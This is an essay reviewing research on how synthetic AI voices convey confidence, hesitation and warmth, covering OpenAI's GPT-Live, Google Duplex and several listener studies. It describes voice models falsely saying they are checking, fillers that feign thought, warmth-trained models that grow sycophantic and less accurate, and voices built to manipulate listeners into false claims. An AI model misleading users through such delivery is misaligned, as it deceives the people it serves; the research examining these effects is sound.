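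The message can express doubt in its wording. The sample backend instructions in OpenAI's guide include reporting when an outcome is unclear and explaining what needs checking. The guide describes no separate field for passing a confidence score to the voice model. One example of backend output does have a field for log probabilities, which are based on the probability the model assigned to each piece of text, but the field is empty and the guide doesn't describe any way for the voice model to use it.

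Developers who run their own backend could add the missing information themselves. The pharmacy's software might query the backend for the dose ten times, get "two" only six times, and instruct the voice model to sound unsure. OpenAI lets developers send the voice model new instructions during a call.

Ten repetitions take time or money, and the voice model would still have to keep the "probably" when it paraphrases a backend answer such as "probably two tablets". It would then have to use a tone that listeners hear as about 60% sure, and neither Kirkland's ratings nor Goupil's show which tone that is.

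Hesitations with other causes create another difficulty. Suppose the pharmacy's system is unsure of half its answers, and the voice says "um" in 60% of those. Suppose it also says "um" in 50% of the answers it is sure of, because of waiting or style. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an answer with an "um" is an unsure one is

$$P(\text{unsure} \mid \text{um}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.55$$

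The customer would have put the probability that the voice was unsure at 0.5 without hearing anything, so the "um" is almost worthless as a sign of doubt. If the voice said "um" in only 10% of its sure answers, the probability after an "um" would be about 0.86. A developer who wants hesitation to be informative therefore has to remove most of the hesitations that serve other purposes, which may be the ones that make the voice pleasant.

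### A hundred noises in twenty minutes

ChatGPT's voice seems to use many filler words and conversational noises. In TechRadar's *I spent 20 minutes counting everything I hate about ChatGPT's new voice*, the journalist Becca Caddy, who disliked the latest version, counted more than 100 in roughly 20 minutes with several voices. A voice named Maple said "hmmm" 20 times in about five minutes. Caddy also heard breaths, sighs, pauses in the middle of a thought, and pitch that rose at the ends of sentences.

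This is one person's count, and she went looking for things that annoyed her. Her total also includes sounds that aren't hesitations, such as "ooooh" and "yeah, totally". But the differences between the voices may matter. Vale, a British voice, said "hmmm" less often and used "ohhh yeeeahs" and long "suuuures" instead. Arbor, also British, made far fewer of these noises but paused in odd places. If the same pattern held when each voice answered the same questions, the amount of hesitation would depend partly on which voice the user picked, and switching from Maple to Arbor would mean fewer "hmms" but not surer answers.

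Caddy knew throughout that the hesitation wasn't genuine and never took the voice for a person, but she still found herself talking more naturally and opening up. Google promised that Duplex would tell people they were talking to a machine. Caddy's experience gives some reason to doubt that this stops people from responding to the machine's mannerisms, though it concerns engagement rather than belief.

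Phrases about checking can also cover a delay. TechRadar's *Ya está disponible el nuevo modelo de voz GPT-Live de ChatGPT* reports from OpenAI's launch demonstration that the voice says things like "let me check that for you" when it delegates a question. According to the report, this tells the user what is happening and makes the wait seem shorter.

Users evidently heard such phrases often enough for the repetition to become a problem. On 15 October 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-Live-1.1 and a smaller version named Quip. According to OpenAI's release notes, the update adds new voices, more natural accents and a wider range of short phrases to tell users when it is searching. Xataka's *ChatGPT ya tenía algunas de las voces más naturales de la IA* points out that the wider range of phrases makes the voice less repetitive but doesn't make the searches faster.

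If a voice says "checking" whenever a search begins and at no other time, users can learn that the word means a search, much as they learn what a ringing tone means. Twenty different phrases are harder to learn, and they sound more like a person thinking aloud. Whether this makes the voice harder to understand in practice would depend on how clear each phrase is, since users don't need to learn what "I'm searching the web now" means.

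Checking phrases appear in a transcript, so anyone with access to the system's logs can compare them with what the system was doing. A "hmm" can suggest the same thing without stating it, and it may leave no written trace. Uberti and Malkani explain that OpenAI's software divides the continuous conversation into separate messages for ChatGPT's display and for parts of its analytics and safety systems, and that a brief "mm hmm" while the user is talking shouldn't necessarily become a separate message. Leaving such sounds out can make the transcript easier to read, but someone reviewing a complaint from the written record may not find the sound that misled the user.

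### Hesitation and confidence as settings

Outside developers can ask for these mannerisms. OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* gives sample instructions for different characters. A whiteboard brainstorming partner should speak with "a relaxed, musing cadence, and little thinking pauses". An encouraging coach should make about eight to twelve small reactions in half a minute while the caller talks. A radio announcer should talk as fast as possible and "sound confident and lively". For an earlier voice model, OpenAI suggested a customer service agent whose tone is "warm, concise, confident, never fawning", though it also advised developers in regulated fields to favour a neutral, precise tone.

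These instructions set how the system speaks before anyone has asked a question. The whiteboard partner will pause as if thinking, even over an idea it produced at once, and the customer service agent will sound confident about a refund policy whether or not it has the current version. The whiteboard partner's pauses are probably harmless, because a user who wants loose ideas doesn't need to know how sure the system is of each. On a pharmacy's phone line, the same "thinking pauses" could lead a customer to believe that the system had considered their case.

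OpenAI's instructions guard against a false impression from sound in at least one place. They tell a sample fractions tutor to say "mm-hm" only occasionally, and without implying that the pupil's answer is right or wrong. If a pupil says "one half plus one third is two fifths", a warm "mm-hm" could easily sound like approval of a wrong answer. The same care could extend to other sounds and to pauses, so that the assistant pauses as if working something out only when it is doing so.

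In the guide, OpenAI also warns developers that a spoken promise such as "I'm checking that" does not confirm that work in the backend has started. The voice model can say it is checking without having requested any work. To prevent this, the developer's instructions should tell the model to request the work through a special marker in its output and not to guess the result while it waits. Some of the sample instructions also forbid it to invent progress.

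If the voice says "I'm checking that" when it isn't checking anything, it has made a false statement, and the transcript alone would show what it said. A "hmm" in the same situation states nothing, but it may give the listener the same false belief. Developers who try to prevent the false statement have the same reason to prevent the misleading "hmm", though it is harder to define and harder to find afterwards.

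### What OpenAI measured

Before launch, OpenAI had people compare GPT-Live with Advanced Voice Mode, the version it replaced, in matched conversations of five to ten minutes. They judged turn-taking, interruptions, flow and how natural each conversation felt, and said which they preferred overall. They strongly preferred both GPT‑Live‑1 and the smaller GPT‑Live‑1 mini to Advanced Voice Mode.

Such ratings don't measure whether the voice gave a fair impression of the system's confidence. A well-timed "hmm" makes a conversation flow better whether or not it reflects real uncertainty. As with other preference ratings, people also gave these before they had much chance to learn which answers were wrong. Google's user studies of Duplex had the same limitation, since they showed that hesitations sounded natural but didn't show what people believed because of them.

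When OpenAI released GPT-Live to developers in September, it reported a 30-percentage-point improvement over an earlier voice model on Full Duplex Bench, a test of conversational behaviour. OpenAI's evaluations include how well a system handles pauses, interruptions and listening sounds, and how quickly it begins to reply. A system could begin sooner by saying "let me see" without answering any sooner, and a test of speed doesn't distinguish that filler from an answer. OpenAI hasn't said that it trained GPT-Live to use fillers this way.

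The safety tests in the system card concern other risks. For one set, OpenAI took recordings from users who had agreed to share them, removed personal information, transcribed the audio, generated the model's replies and evaluated their safety. It built each category around cases that the older voice models hadn't handled ideally, so the scores don't represent ordinary use. For the other set, it wrote difficult requests based on its safety policies and converted them into synthetic speech.

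On the users' recordings, GPT-Live generally did as well as the older models or better. The exceptions were GPT-Live-1's score on emotional reliance, which concerns users who come to depend on an AI for emotional support, and the mini version's score on sexual content. The first fell from 0.88 to 0.82, which OpenAI says is not statistically significant, and the second from 0.97 to 0.95. On the synthetic requests, the new models did at least as well as the older ones in every category.

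The drop in the emotional reliance score is compatible with a substantial change or with none. If the score is the share of acceptable replies, unacceptable ones rose from 12 in 100 to 18 in 100, a 50% increase. OpenAI had picked cases that were hard for the older models. That choice, if it had any effect, should have favoured the new model. But a gap of this size can easily arise by chance in a small test. If each reply simply passes or fails and each model answers a separate set of prompts, a difference of 0.06 would need about 270 prompts per model to reach the usual threshold for significance. OpenAI says it is adding longer-term measurement of emotional reliance after launch, which may settle the question.

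OpenAI also had staff and outsiders try to make the system misbehave, a practice known as red teaming. They worked in several languages, with the system's outer safeguards switched off. The behaviours they tried to elicit included impersonation, scams and manipulation, content about self-harm, and attempts to identify a speaker. "Scams and manipulation" could include a deliberately misleading tone, but the card contains no results about tone.

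The card reports no test of whether GPT-Live's tone matches its actual confidence, or whether its pauses and fillers mislead users about what it is doing. A model could pass every test in the card while sounding equally sure of everything, or while saying "hmm" before answers it already had. The lack of such tests doesn't show that GPT-Live misleads people in practice. OpenAI has measured how pleasant the voice is and how safe its replies are, but those results are weak evidence of whether the voice gives accurate impressions.

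### When a filler is honest

The main defence of these sounds is that conversation needs them. Silence on a phone line may mean that the other party is thinking, did not hear, or has lost the connection. A short "let me see" keeps the caller from repeating the question or hanging up. OpenAI advises developers using gpt-realtime-2, another of its voice models, to avoid awkward silence by having it speak a short introduction before it works on a task. An "mm-hmm" from the listener similarly lets a person continue without stopping to ask whether anyone is there.

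The defence is strong when the sound accompanies work that has started, stops soon after the work does, and means "please wait" to the listener. OpenAI's tools allow developers to meet the first condition. The automatic acknowledgement in the pharmacy example follows a request to the backend, so "Let me check" is true when the customer hears it. OpenAI also tells developers to match spoken updates to the verified state of the task, with "I'm checking the available appointments" while the work continues and "You're booked" only after it has succeeded. The hesitations that Duplex used while it was still processing would also meet the first condition.

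A filler meant as "please wait" misleads a customer who hears it as "I'm not sure", even though the system really is working on the answer. Kirkland found that "uh" in the middle of a sentence lowered perceived confidence more than "uh" at the start, which suggests that a system covering a delay would do better to use the filler before the answer begins than between "the dose is" and "two tablets". A plain sentence such as "I'm looking up the leaflet" is safer still, because the customer then knows why the voice has stopped and has less to infer from the way it stopped.

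The defence fails when a hesitation sound doesn't reflect any work by the system. If the voice model already has the dose and says "hmm" because a developer asked for a musing character, no turn needs managing and nobody is waiting for a result. The defence also fails for the "uh" that Duplex used to cover a join between two sounds, and for the delay that Google added after complicated sentences, unless listeners treat these as a manner of speaking and infer nothing from them, as some experienced users may.

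OpenAI says that ChatGPT responds with "mhmm" or "got it" so that users know it is following along. GPT-Live processes the user's speech continuously, so a "mhmm" can truthfully mean that the sound is getting through. But it is poor evidence of understanding, because it often comes before the user has finished the sentence. A pharmacy customer who lists four other medicines and hears "mhmm" after each may assume that the system has noted all four. The pharmacy could check that assumption by having the voice repeat the list before it tells the customer the dose.

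## Warm voices and unearned trust: a study of manipulative synthetic speech

A warm voice suggests that the speaker wishes the listener well, and people readily assume that well-meaning speakers are reliable. Between people, this shortcut is often reasonable. A pharmacist who cares about a customer, for example, has a motive to check the dose. But kind people can still be wrong.

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines a language model's warmth as the degree to which its output leads users to infer positive intent. The idea comes from social psychology, which separates warmth (whether someone seems to intend help or harm) from competence (whether they are able to help).

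Developers can adjust how warm a synthetic voice sounds. Researchers at the University of Texas at El Paso found that people pronounce words less precisely when they express positive feelings, and built a model that predicts how much of this imprecision to add to synthetic speech. According to Marshburn (2026), in *UTEP researchers aim to make AI voices sound warm and more natural*, the project's leader, Nigel Ward, hopes people will be able to "feel how they actually feel about things", where "they" are the AI voices. But software can add the imprecision whether or not the system has feelings or has checked the facts it gives, such as a drug dose. The reason for treating a warm human voice as a sign of reliability therefore does not apply to a synthetic one.

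### Three effects of a warm voice

If a spoken model gives the answer about the tablets in a warm voice, the warmth may raise the listener's trust whether or not the answer is correct. It may also imply feelings that the system may not have.

The working definition of misleading delivery compares the listener's belief with the system's own information. Say that listeners who hear a plain reading think there is a 0.7 chance that two tablets is the right dose, and that a warm reading raises this to 0.85. (The numbers are invented.)

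| What happens | Model confidence | Does the warm voice mislead? |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rises in a correct, well-supported answer | 0.95 | No, the listener's belief moves closer to the model's |
| Trust rises in a correct answer that was partly luck | 0.6 | Yes |
| Trust rises in a wrong answer, an honest mistake | 0.95 | No, although it may do harm |
| Trust rises in a wrong answer that the model had reason to doubt | 0.6 | Yes |
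| The listener concludes that the model cares about them | Doesn't apply | The definition gives no verdict |
| The listener concludes that the model considered their other pills | It has no information about them | Yes |

The verdicts depend on the model's confidence, not on whether the answer is correct. A listener's belief that the model cares gets a verdict only once it leads the listener to infer something that can be checked.

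Warmth can also raise trust without making the model sound more confident. A listener may think that a kind speaker took more care over the answer. Researchers testing warmth should therefore ask listeners both how likely the answer is to be right and how confident the speaker sounds.

### Five synthetic voices in a shop and an information service

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, tested whether someone could deliberately use synthetic voices to steer people. They studied voices as possible "dark patterns", which are designs that push users into choices that serve the designer.

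The 36 participants were Chinese, with an average age of 22.6. Each used a website that imitated a voice shopping service and a question-answering service. In the shop, the voice recommended a particular product, urged people to buy, or discouraged returns and bad reviews. In the question-answering service, it presented false claims about politics, climate and health. Participants picked an option or moved a slider on a seven-point scale.

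The researchers generated every recording with a commercial Chinese speech engine, using female voices. Besides a neutral voice like that of an ordinary assistant, they designed five others:

- **Authoritative:** slow and low, with few pauses
- **Friendly:** moderately paced and slightly higher, with relaxed pauses
- **Emotional:** varied in pitch, with pauses placed for effect
- **Urgent:** fast and slightly high, with short pauses
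- **Uncertain:** slow, with frequent pauses

Each voice had a normal and an exaggerated version. The friendly and emotional voices come closest to warmth, and they are the only two the researchers used in all the tasks.

In a preliminary test, 24 people identified the type of voice correctly 72.2% of the time, compared with about 17% expected from guessing among six types. But the recordings didn't always match their designs. The normal friendly voice was meant to be higher than the neutral voice, but it averaged 225 hertz against the neutral voice's 248. The urgent voices were slightly slower than the neutral one by the researchers' own measure. The study can therefore show that a voice people recognise as friendly has an effect, but not that any particular pitch or speed causes it.

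### Large effects on choices, mixed effects on trust

The authoritative voice had the largest effect. In the shop, 2.9% of choices went to the target product when the neutral voice presented it, 35.3% with the authoritative voice and 61.7% with the exaggerated authoritative voice. Zhang and colleagues report the rise from 2.9% to 61.7% as an increase of 2,027.6%. In the question-answering service, the share choosing the target, a false claim, rose from 22.7% to 77.3%.

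The percentage increase is so large mainly because the starting share was only 2.9%, or about one choice in 34. If two more people had chosen the product when it had the neutral voice, the increase would have been about 600%. The rise of nearly 59 percentage points is a better summary, and it is still very large, especially since other experiments on AI voices have found small effects or none. Part of the rise may come from novelty, because the target product would also have stood out by sounding different if the competing options kept the neutral voice.

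The results for the two warmer voices are less consistent:

| Task | Friendly voice, compared with neutral | Emotional voice, compared with neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a false political claim | 34.8% to 55.9% | 27.2% to 81.8% |
| Trusting a false climate claim (out of 7) | 4.91 to 4.42 | 4.97 to 5.20 |
| Trusting a false health claim (out of 7) | 4.27 to 3.73 | 4.41 to 3.47 |
| Intending to buy (out of 7) | 2.88 to 3.23 | 3.12 to 3.76 |
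| Responding favourably after a purchase (out of 7) | 3.29 to 3.85 | 3.06 to 3.67 |

The friendly and emotional voices both made people more likely to pick a false claim from a set of options. But when people rated how much they trusted a single claim, the friendly voice lowered their trust in both tasks, and the emotional voice lowered it in one. One participant found the friendly voice too casual for the subject, and another compared it to a sales pitch. In the health task, people trusted even the uncertain voice more than either of the warm voices.

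In the shop, both warm voices raised ratings in both tasks, though exaggerating the emotional voice weakened its effect. Listeners seem to judge whether friendliness suits the occasion. If so, a warm voice may be more persuasive when it recommends a blender than when it explains a medical fact, and developers can't assume that more warmth will produce more trust.

The evidence is also weaker for the ratings than for the choices. In the choice tasks, both the normal and exaggerated voices clearly differed from the neutral one. In the rating tasks, the paper's clear pairwise differences are between manipulated voices, such as emotional and friendly. The neutral voice's share of choices in the political task also varied, from 22.7% to 34.8%, depending on which voice it was compared with.

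The working definition applies most easily to the false claims. The researchers knew that the claims were false, so if their knowledge counts as the system's information, any voice that made listeners believe the claims more was misleading. The shop is different because its product information was genuine. Someone who wants a product more after hearing a lively voice hasn't necessarily acquired a false belief, but the voice may still have manipulated them.

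### Did the tone do it?

Zhang and colleagues say they focused on voice without directly manipulating the text, but they also report making minimal changes to the texts so that words and voice would fit together. The study is therefore close to a matched-transcript test, but not strictly one. If the friendly voice also had slightly friendlier wording, some of its effect is due to the words.

They also conclude that listeners' perception of tone, intonation and timbre mediated the effects. In statistics, this means that the voice changes a perception, which in turn changes the behaviour. One common way to test it uses two equations:

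$$M = i_1 + aX$$

$$Y = i_2 + c'X + bM$$

Here $X$ is 1 for a warm voice and 0 for a neutral one, $M$ is how warm the listener finds it, and $Y$ is how much they trust the answer. The constants $i_1$ and $i_2$ are starting levels. The product $ab$ is the part of the voice's effect on trust that is due to perceived warmth, and $c'$ is the rest. A warm voice could raise trust even with $ab$ near zero, for instance because it was easier to understand.

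Zhang and colleagues did not run such a test. Their evidence comes from half-hour interviews in which participants reviewed recordings of their sessions and explained their decisions. Depending on the task, 14 to 22 of the 36 participants mentioned that the voice had mattered. They cited intonation most often, followed by timbre and tone. One participant inferred good will from warmth, reporting that the emotional voice "made me feel like the speaker genuinely cared about my understanding".

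The interviews make it plausible that perceived tone was part of the cause, but people can be wrong about what they listen for, as Goupil's listeners were about average pitch.

Recognising a voice's style did not protect participants from its influence. When asked afterwards, they named the style correctly 76.1% of the time, but they raised no suspicions during the tasks. The few who noticed changes in the voice thought they were normal for voice shopping or news reading.

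### One language and one gender of voice

All the recordings were in Mandarin, a tonal language in which pitch helps to identify words. A change of pitch that sounds friendly in English might therefore have a different effect in Mandarin. People from different cultures also differ in how they express and recognise emotion in the voice. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Western listeners might be more alert to rushed speech, and listeners in East Asia more responsive to authority, but did not test either idea.

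They also didn't test male voices. They expect a male voice would make the authoritative style more effective and the emotional style less so, because listeners tend to associate men's voices with authority and women's with friendliness. Companies may already choose voices this way. In LSE's *Should we trust the voice of AI*, a researcher named Schmitt notes that designers have given male voices to security tasks and female voices to domestic ones. A study with only female voices can't show how much of a friendly voice's effect depends on this stereotype.

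Zhang and colleagues also found no significant overall effect of age or education, and they treat this as proof that the manipulation works generally. Their sample can't support that conclusion because most participants were within two years of the average age. The study therefore has almost no data on older people, who might call a pharmacy more often.

### Training for warmth changes the words

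Ibrahim and colleagues studied text models, but their results bear on how to test a warm voice. They collected 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and instructed GPT-4o to make each one warmer without changing its meaning or facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each model with its original version on questions about trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. Some questions also included a remark about the user's feelings or a mistaken belief.

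Across 439,792 observations, the warm models were less accurate than the original models. On questions with no added context, training for warmth raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average. The increase was 8.6 points for medical questions and 4.9 for trivia. When the user mentioned feeling sad, the gap grew to 11.9 points. Warm models were also about 40% more likely to agree with a user's false belief.

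In an example published by the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), a user asked whether the Apollo moon landings were real. The original model confirmed that they were, while the warm model replied that it was important to acknowledge "lots of differing opinions".

To check whether any retraining would have damaged the models, the researchers trained three of the five on replies rewritten in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates did not consistently rise, ranging from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, depending on the test. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on the knowledge test. These results are good evidence that the warm style caused the errors, though the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways. All five models date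 from 2024, and newer ones may handle the conflict better. Ibrahim told PsyPost, in *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic*, that she didn't think the lesson was "warmth is bad".

The training replies were supposed to keep their facts, but the models trained on them still changed their answers to new questions. If a developer makes a spoken model warmer and users begin to trust wrong answers, the cause may be that the model gives more wrong answers or words them more agreeably, rather than its voice.

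Let $B(w, d)$ be how strongly listeners believe a claim when they hear words $w$ with delivery $d$. Let $w_0$ and $d_0$ be the original words and delivery, and $w_1$ and $d_1$ the warm ones. The total change is then

$$B(w_1,d_1) - B(w_0,d_0) = \big[B(w_1,d_0) - B(w_0,d_0)\big] + \big[B(w_1,d_1) - B(w_1,d_0)\big]$$

Comparing a warm product with its predecessor measures only the combined effect of the new words and the warm voice. To separate the two, an experimenter also needs a recording of the new words in the original voice. The difference between the predecessor and this recording is the effect of the words. The difference between this recording and the warm product is the effect of the voice, and only this part can count as misleading delivery.

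How hard this is depends on the system's design. In a chain, a developer can change the synthesiser's setting and leave the language model alone. In a system where one instruction shapes both wording and tone, asking for a warm manner may change both. Ibrahim and colleagues found that instructing three of their models to be warm could also reduce accuracy, though the effect was smaller and less consistent than with training.

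### Warmth doesn't always win trust

Warm text would also persuade people if warmth automatically made them believe a speaker. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested this with 407 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier, where experts recommended setting money aside for risks. They decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then chatted in writing with an assistant that argued against the experts.

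The assistant gave everyone the same arguments. For half the participants, it added greetings, praise and emojis. Independently of this, it gave half of all participants explanations built around their job, studies or hobbies.

The plain, impersonal assistant persuaded people most. Warmth alone and personal explanations alone each reduced the shift away from the experts by about 7 points on the 100-point scale, but an assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. Neither made a detectable difference to trust or to people's final decisions. In every group, more than half of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat.

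Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Yazan and colleagues ran a statistical test of mediation. They found no sign that warmth influenced persuasion or decisions through trust, and their estimates were close to zero.

Emojis are a poor substitute for a tone of voice, and Yazan and colleagues suggest that the emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent. Participants rated even the neutral assistant as fairly warm, at 4.49 out of 7, which left less room for improvement. The scenario was fictional, so bad decisions had no real consequences. The experiment therefore provides little direct evidence about warm voices. But it is evidence against a general rule that friendliness increases trust, and it is consistent with complaints from Zhang's participants that a friendly voice sounded like a salesman.

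A University of Kansas study measured something different, though its findings seem to show the opposite. KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* reports that Andrew Chen's team surveyed 277 users of AI voice assistants and used structural equation modelling, which estimates several relations between survey answers at once. People who found their assistant more humanlike enjoyed it more, and people who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. Humanlike qualities were related to lower perceived risk mainly through enjoyment, not directly, and the relation was stronger when people felt more comfortable.

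Chen describes this as comfort leading people to forget about risk. But worrying less about security may instead lead people to enjoy their assistants more, and a survey taken at a single time can't establish which came first. "Humanlike" also covers more than warmth. The survey doesn't show that anyone's belief about risk was false, since it compared people's answers with one another, not with the actual security of their devices.

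There is some experimental evidence that adding a voice raises trust in information. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) found that people rated a system's information as more accurate when they could hear it as well as read it than when they could only read it. This comparison tested the presence of a voice, so it doesn't show what a warm voice adds to a plain one.

### The case for a warm voice

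People may find a cold voice so unpleasant that they hang up before hearing an accurate answer. Some of Zhang's participants felt dismissed by a calm reply. Zhang and colleagues also review earlier research, which found that an empathetic voice makes an interaction feel easier and more intimate.

The most substantial evidence on well-being comes from Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks, through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive. After adjusting for time spent, both voice groups reported less loneliness and less emotional dependence on the chatbot than the text group. The differences were small. On a four-point scale, loneliness was 0.04 points lower with the neutral voice and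 0.03 points lower with the engaging one.

These figures are stronger evidence for the benefits of voice than for those of warmth, since the neutral voice did as well on loneliness. The advantages over text also faded with heavy use. Heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and showed more problematic use than heavy users of text, but this pattern wasn't clear for the engaging voice. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion report, adds that people who began with high emotional dependence became less dependent with the engaging voice than with text.

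The trial's instructions for the engaging voice changed what ChatGPT said as well as how it sounded, so the effect of tone alone is unknown. People also talked to the engaging voice for longer, 6.2 minutes a day against 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text, and longer use went with more loneliness and dependence. An appealing voice might therefore do harm by keeping people talking, and adjusting for time leaves out that effect. OpenAI's later test of GPT-Live doesn't resolve this. The score for emotional reliance fell, but the drop may be due to chance.

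There is less evidence that warmth makes people more willing to seek help. Croucher (2026), in *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone*, suggests that elderly callers may find a health line easier to use if it has a natural-sounding voice, but warns that the same warmth will make them less wary when a scammer uses it. This is a reasonable expectation, not a finding. *Voice Agents* (2026), a research survey, notes that tone and timing can affect what users are willing to say. It also warns that ratings from short sessions don't predict how a longer relationship with a voice will turn out, and that a system that seems empathetic may not understand emotion.

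A health line could test the benefit and the risk together by randomly assigning callers to a warm or a plain voice reading the same script. It could record how many callers stay on the line and describe their symptoms. Afterwards, it could ask them how likely the advice is to be right and whether they believe the system took their other medicines into account.

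## Do listeners act on an AI's tone? Forecasts, phone calls and cloned voices

Experiments on tone can measure whether listeners notice that a voice sounds sure, doubtful or warm, how much they like the speaker, how strongly they believe the answer, and whether they act on it. One of these can change without the others. For example, a customer may notice that the voice on a pharmacy's phone line sounds sure of the dose but still read the leaflet, or may dislike the voice but take the tablets anyway. The working definition of misleading delivery concerns belief, but harm usually depends on action.

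Several studies of synthetic voices found that some feature of the voice had no effect on belief or action. How much such a result means depends on the size of the sample. If a study compares two groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ people, the smallest difference it has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

$$d \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

where $d$ is the difference between the group averages, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread between people). The 2.8 assumes the usual 5% threshold for significance. Researchers conventionally call a $d$ of 0.2 small and 0.8 large. With 25 people in each group, a study can reliably detect only large effects, and detecting a small one takes about 390 in each.

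### Confident and doubtful clones

Listeners can't respond to a confident tone unless the synthesiser produces one. *Voice-Cloning Artificial-Intelligence Speakers Can Also Mimic Human-Specific Vocal Expression* (2023) tested whether cloned voices do, using 2,700 recordings. Ten Mandarin speakers read 30 statements in confident, doubtful and neutral voices, and the researchers used Huawei's voice assistant to make a separate clone of each speaker's three tones. The clones showed much the same acoustic patterns as the people. Software trained on either the human or the cloned recordings could classify tone in the other set better than chance.

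In these recordings, confident voices had a higher average pitch than neutral ones, and doubtful voices had a lower one. But Kirkland's listeners, who heard synthetic English, judged low-pitched speech the most confident. The vocal features that make a speaker sound confident in one language may therefore not do so in another.

*Does Speech Prosody Shape Social Perception Equally for AI and Human Voices?* (2025) played 320 recordings of eight speakers and their voice clones to forty native speakers of Chinese. The voices stated facts about geography and trivia in a confident or doubtful tone. Listeners rated each recording on 16 seven-point scales, including how confident and how trustworthy the speaker sounded. The clones seem to have lost part of the vocal cue to confidence. Doubtful clones matched the pitch of doubtful people, but confident clones had a lower pitch than confident people.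 Listeners also rated the clones as less confident than the human speakers overall, by 0.45 standard deviations.

Listeners rated recordings as more trustworthy when they sounded more confident. Each standard deviation increase in rated confidence went with a trustworthiness rating 1.05 points higher for clones and 0.97 points higher for people. The paper treats this as an effect of confident delivery, but its regressions used the listeners' own ratings of confidence, not the speaker's intended tone. A listener who liked a recording may have rated it highly on both. The result is therefore weak evidence that a developer could raise trust by making a clone sound more confident, although it is good evidence that people who hear confidence in a clone also tend to find it trustworthy. The listeners also never said whether they believed the statements.

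The researchers chose their sample size to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, so they could have missed smaller ones. But their analysis also makes small differences look more certain than they are, because it treats about 12,700 sets of ratings from only 40 listeners as independent.

### Liking the speaker without believing more

The same study gives mixed evidence on whether people like a confident clone. Listeners found clones more attractive and pleasant when they also found them more confident. But the researchers also combined the 16 scales into broader measures of social appeal and expressiveness, and greater expressiveness went with greater appeal in people but not in clones. Both results can hold because the expressiveness measure mixes confidence with loudness, speed and squeakiness.

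In conversation, too, how much people like an AI may not match how much they believe it. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) studied 616 people in the United Kingdom. Most of them talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, while a control group only recorded their own views. The researchers told the model to defend one side or the other, or gave it no side. People's opinions moved towards whichever side the model defended, and moved further when that was the feminist side. Opinions also moved in the feminist direction when the model had no assigned side.

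Another AI model then checked the transcripts for sycophancy, which here means flattering users or softening every disagreement until it no longer challenges them. It found sycophancy in nearly all the conversations. Sycophancy was related to how people experienced the conversation but not to how much their opinions changed.

This suggests that people can enjoy flattery without changing their minds because of it. But nearly every conversation was sycophantic, which left few others to compare them with. If 5% of the 452 conversations had been free of flattery (an invented figure), the experiment would have compared 23 people with 429, and could have detected only a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. The transcripts also leave out tone, and the model used the same speech synthesiser throughout, so the experiment didn't test whether a warmer voice would have persuaded anyone.

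### Changing minds by phone

The largest of these experiments on how a voice affects persuasion, led by Ethan Busby of Brigham Young University and published in PNAS, varied the voice's gender. In May and June 2025, roughly 4,300 US adults answered three questions about government spending on defence and three about government spending on aid to the poor. An AI then phoned each person to discuss one of the two subjects in a male- or female-sounding voice (Dolan, 2026, *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*).

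The caller was a chain of the kind described earlier, with GPT-4o as its language model. According to Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, the researchers used 14 voices with various accents, and the calls lasted two to three minutes. The AI asked what the person thought and then argued for the opposite view. The researchers had told people beforehand that they would be dealing with an AI, but the AI didn't repeat this on the phone.

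An AI caller allows a comparison of male and female voices that is nearly impossible with human callers. Men and women often differ in how they phrase an argument as well as in how they sound, and even trained actors struggle to keep their manner constant in a live conversation. Here the AI was given the same instructions for both voices.

The calls moved people towards the AI's position on average, and male and female voices were about equally persuasive. People changed their minds more about defence than about aid to the poor, and women changed theirs more than men did. Because listeners' gender can't be randomly assigned, the difference between men and women may be due to something else that varies with gender.

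The experiment had about 2,150 people for each gender of voice, enough to detect a difference of about 0.09 standard deviations. It is therefore strong evidence that the voice's gender made little or no overall difference to these calls.

The evidence on particular arguments is weaker. *The Sound of Persuasion*, the research group's summary of the project, reports important penalties for female-sounding voices that took positions at odds with gender stereotypes. Век describes a small penalty, which the researchers found in an exploratory analysis and which needs further testing. If the calls divided evenly between the two subjects and the two sides of each, about 540 people heard each gender of voice argue a given side, enough to detect a difference of about 0.17. Checking several subgroups also makes it more likely that a difference will appear by chance.

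None of this bears on confidence or warmth, which Busby's team didn't set out to vary. Male and female voices can both sound hesitant or firm. Other features of a voice may well matter. Nautilus, a science magazine, reports research in which people found voices similar to their own more persuasive.

GPT-4o composed its replies during the call, so the experiment also wasn't a matched-transcript test. People may have answered a male voice differently from a female one, which would have changed what the model argued next. The model received only text, so it couldn't adapt its arguments to the voice directly. The results also can't show whether the voice moved anyone away from what the system had grounds to believe, because views about public spending aren't simply right or wrong.

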